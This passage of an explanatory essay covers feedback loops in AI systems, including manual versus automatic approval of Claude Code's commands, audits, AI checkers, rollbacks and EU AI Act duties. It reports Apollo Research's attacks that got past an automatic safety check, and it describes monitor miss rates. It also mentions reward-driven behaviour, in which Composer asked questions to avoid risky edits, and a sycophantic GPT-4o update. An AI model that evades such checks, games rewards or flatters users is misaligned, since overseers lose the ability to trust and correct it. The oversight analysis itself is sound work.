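The company's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety system flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The company didn't randomly assign users to the two modes. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so a mode that set off more false alarms would look safer.

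Both readings are partly right. People pay less attention to individual steps, but those steps were getting little useful attention anyway, and people may think harder about fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, although some of those rejections must be matters of taste. Intervening when needed works best when failures are easy to see, and Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test. A user who watches an agent draft a contract might never see a reason to interrupt, even if the draft is flawed.

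### Audits and delayed ratings

Audits act on the third link of the loop, from use to feedback. An auditor compares a sample of outputs with ground truth, meaning answers established independently of the usual reviewers. The developer must keep the audit cases out of training, or the model may learn those cases without improving on others.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a small audit of Claude Code's automatic check. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the check. Apollo then tested the improved check on other attacks Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. If Apollo had reused the shared attacks, the results could not have shown whether the check had improved generally or only against those attacks.

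Planting known errors, as in the experiment with the testers, is another way to establish ground truth. Simply adding a second reviewer is less reliable. If two reviewers miss errors independently of each other, a standard estimate of the total is

errors found by A × errors found by B / errors found by both

In the experiment, people caught 143 dangerous commands and the automatic check caught 937, including 137 that people also caught. The formula gives a total of 978 dangerous commands, but the true total was 1,053. People refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the check blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it let through, or about 5%. The commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

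The estimate gets worse as reviewers become more alike. If two people can recognise only the same 40 errors out of 100, and each finds a random 30 of those, the formula gives a total of about 40 errors, because neither person reports any of the other 60.

The main cost of an audit is skilled labour. Checking 2,000 formulas for ten minutes each takes about 333 hours. Planted errors take less labour to score, but they may not resemble real ones. A developer who uses audit scores to pick the best of many versions also makes the audit part of the feedback loop, so auditors need fresh cases. Advice about a quarrel may have no ground truth to check it against.

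Delayed ratings also act on the third link, because people give them after seeing the consequences. Anthropic's data on Claude suggest, though only indirectly, that this would help with bad advice people come to regret but not with false beliefs they still hold.

Delayed surveys can mislead developers because people who received bad advice are more likely to have left. Suppose 100 people receive good advice from an assistant and 100 receive bad advice. Three months later, 20 people from the first group and 5 from the second still use the assistant and answer a survey. The developer concludes that 80% of the advice was good, although only half was. Contacting the people who left would reduce this error, but the developer would have to keep records linking them to their conversations for months.

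### Using AI to check AI

AI-assisted review acts mainly on the second link, because it changes how thoroughly people can check the work they delegate. Fatigue doesn't affect an automatic checker, and in the Claude Code experiment the checker's success rate stayed the same regardless of session length. But the experiment compared the checker with people working alone, so it doesn't show how well people work with a checker's advice.

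Wrong advice can make people's judgement worse. Deman cites a study of 30 physicians in which incorrect automated diagnoses reduced diagnostic accuracy from about 85% to 42% among fellows and from 86% to 27% among the other physicians. People can also take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

A person who checks the same thing as a program may add little. If the testers' refusals had counted alongside the automatic check, 943 of the 1,053 commands would have been stopped, six more than with the program alone. A person would be more useful on decisions the program handles badly, if the developer can identify them.

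False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 commands are dangerous, and a checker blocks 89% of those and 1% of the safe ones. It blocks 89 dangerous commands and 999 safe ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. Someone who reviewed every alarm could easily slip back into approving the blocked commands by habit. Anthropic reports how often its check blocked dangerous commands in the experiment, but not how often it blocked safe ones.

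A checker also misses some failures. Anthropic reports that its check missed 12% of Apollo's attacks before the improvements and 7% after. Apollo built those attacks to expose weaknesses, so these rates don't show how often the check fails in ordinary use.

### Showing doubt, announcing changes and slowing down

A system that shows where it is uncertain affects the first link, from performance to beliefs. This can help people decide what to check, as long as the system signals uncertainty where it is likely to be wrong. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign of some calibration but warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Showing uncertainty also interrupts people more often and leads them to set aside more good answers. Rewarding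 expressions of uncertainty can also backfire, as it did when Composer learned to ask questions instead of making edits that might be wrong.

Notices about changed behaviour also affect the first link in the loop. A useful notice has to include where the errors are now. Players in the game with Marvin needed to know which objects it had started getting wrong, not that its overall accuracy had risen.

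CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a notice would have to reach more than the immediate users. A hospital has one system that estimates the risk of surgery and another that uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm about a ward patient. The first system's provider recalibrates it, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those its developers tested it on, and may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

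To write a useful notice, a developer has to test where behaviour has changed, which takes time and money. Frequent notices would also go unread, and a product that changed every five hours would produce nearly five a day.

Slower updates, like the penalty for agreement, act on the fourth link, from feedback to the model. They give developers time to collect evidence that is slow to appear. If the harm from a bad answer takes 30 days to appear, a developer who updates every five hours could release 144 versions in the meantime. But slower updates also leave known faults in place for longer. If an update would prevent 1,000 wrong formulas a day, delaying it by 30 days allows 30,000 of them.

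A developer can respond quickly to a problem by rolling back to an earlier version of the model. OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update shows that this can work, but only once somebody notices the problem. Rollback also brings back the old model's faults and loses any improvements in the new one. It does not restore users' earlier habits, and answers from the withdrawn model may already be in the training data for the next one.

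### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates feedback loops directly, but only in systems it classes as high-risk. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amending law published in July 2026 postponed most of the rules for these systems. The table lists the current dates, from AI Act Explorer's *Article 113*.

| High-risk group | Examples | Articles 14 and 15 apply from |
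|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Hiring, education, law enforcement, access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws listed in Annex I, and their safety components | Medical devices, machinery, toys | 2 August 2028 |

A general chatbot usually belongs to neither group, so these rules wouldn't cover the bookkeeper's assistant or most advice about quarrels. How the chatbot is used can change this. According to CERRE, a company that builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a general chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear how the rules apply when personnel staff use an ordinary office assistant to summarise and compare CVs.

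Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing ...", and take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain (European Commission, *Article 15*).

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and override or stop them. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since the testers in Anthropic's study knew they were under evaluation and still approved most of the dangerous commands. Article 14 doesn't generally require people to approve every action, and Anthropic argues that rules should not. The company benefits if regulators agree, but its experiment supports the argument.

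Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life. The data could expose selective detection if providers include independent audits, but could repeat it if they only count complaints. The law amending the Act gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template.

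Article 72 of the Act was not postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027, because the rules that define high-risk systems were postponed.

Under strict conditions, the amending law also lets developers of AI systems that aren't high-risk process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct harmful bias. The provision specifically mentions cases where outputs influence future inputs. It doesn't require developers to carry out these checks.

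### Does Article 15(4) cover retraining between releases?

Most developers don't let a released model change its own weights as people use it. They collect data, train a new version and release that. It is unclear whether such a product "continues to learn".

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets Article 15(4) as covering online learning, in which a model keeps updating as new data arrive. The paper contrasts this with offline models, which train once on a fixed dataset. A model that its developer retrains every few months falls between the two.

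The European Commission's *Recital 128* supports a narrow reading of continued learning, which it describes as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A new version that staff train, test and decide to release doesn't fit that description well. But recitals explain a law's purpose and aren't strictly binding, and the purpose of Article 15(4) supports a broader reading, because biased outputs can shape the next version's training data whether or not the update is automatic.

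In an example from CERRE, a personnel department regularly retrains a hiring tool on the latest 12 months of applications. Suppose the tool ranks graduates of one college too low and the company therefore hires few of them. If the new training data include those hiring decisions, they will seem to confirm the low ranking, and nobody will learn how well the rejected applicants would have done. CERRE treats such routine retraining as a grey area under a related rule on when a changed system needs a new assessment before use.

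A developer could gain only so much by arguing that its product doesn't continue to learn and so escapes Article 15(4), because the same argument would make it harder to claim an exemption under Recital 128. Under that recital, a high-risk system counts as new and needs a new assessment after any change that may affect whether it complies with the Act. Changes to systems that continue to learn are exempt if the provider planned them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

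The narrow reading of Article 15(4) fits the wording better. Even under that reading, the provision would probably cover a high-risk product that automatically retrained itself on users' reactions every few hours, but not one whose staff train and approve a new version each year. No court has had to decide, because the provision doesn't apply yet.

Nolte and colleagues point out that feedback loops outside Article 15(4) may still fall under Article 15(1), which requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and to perform consistently throughout their life. But the Act doesn't define consistent performance or specify how to measure it. If a provider measures accuracy using reviewers who overlook the same errors every year, the system can look consistently accurate while those errors become more common.
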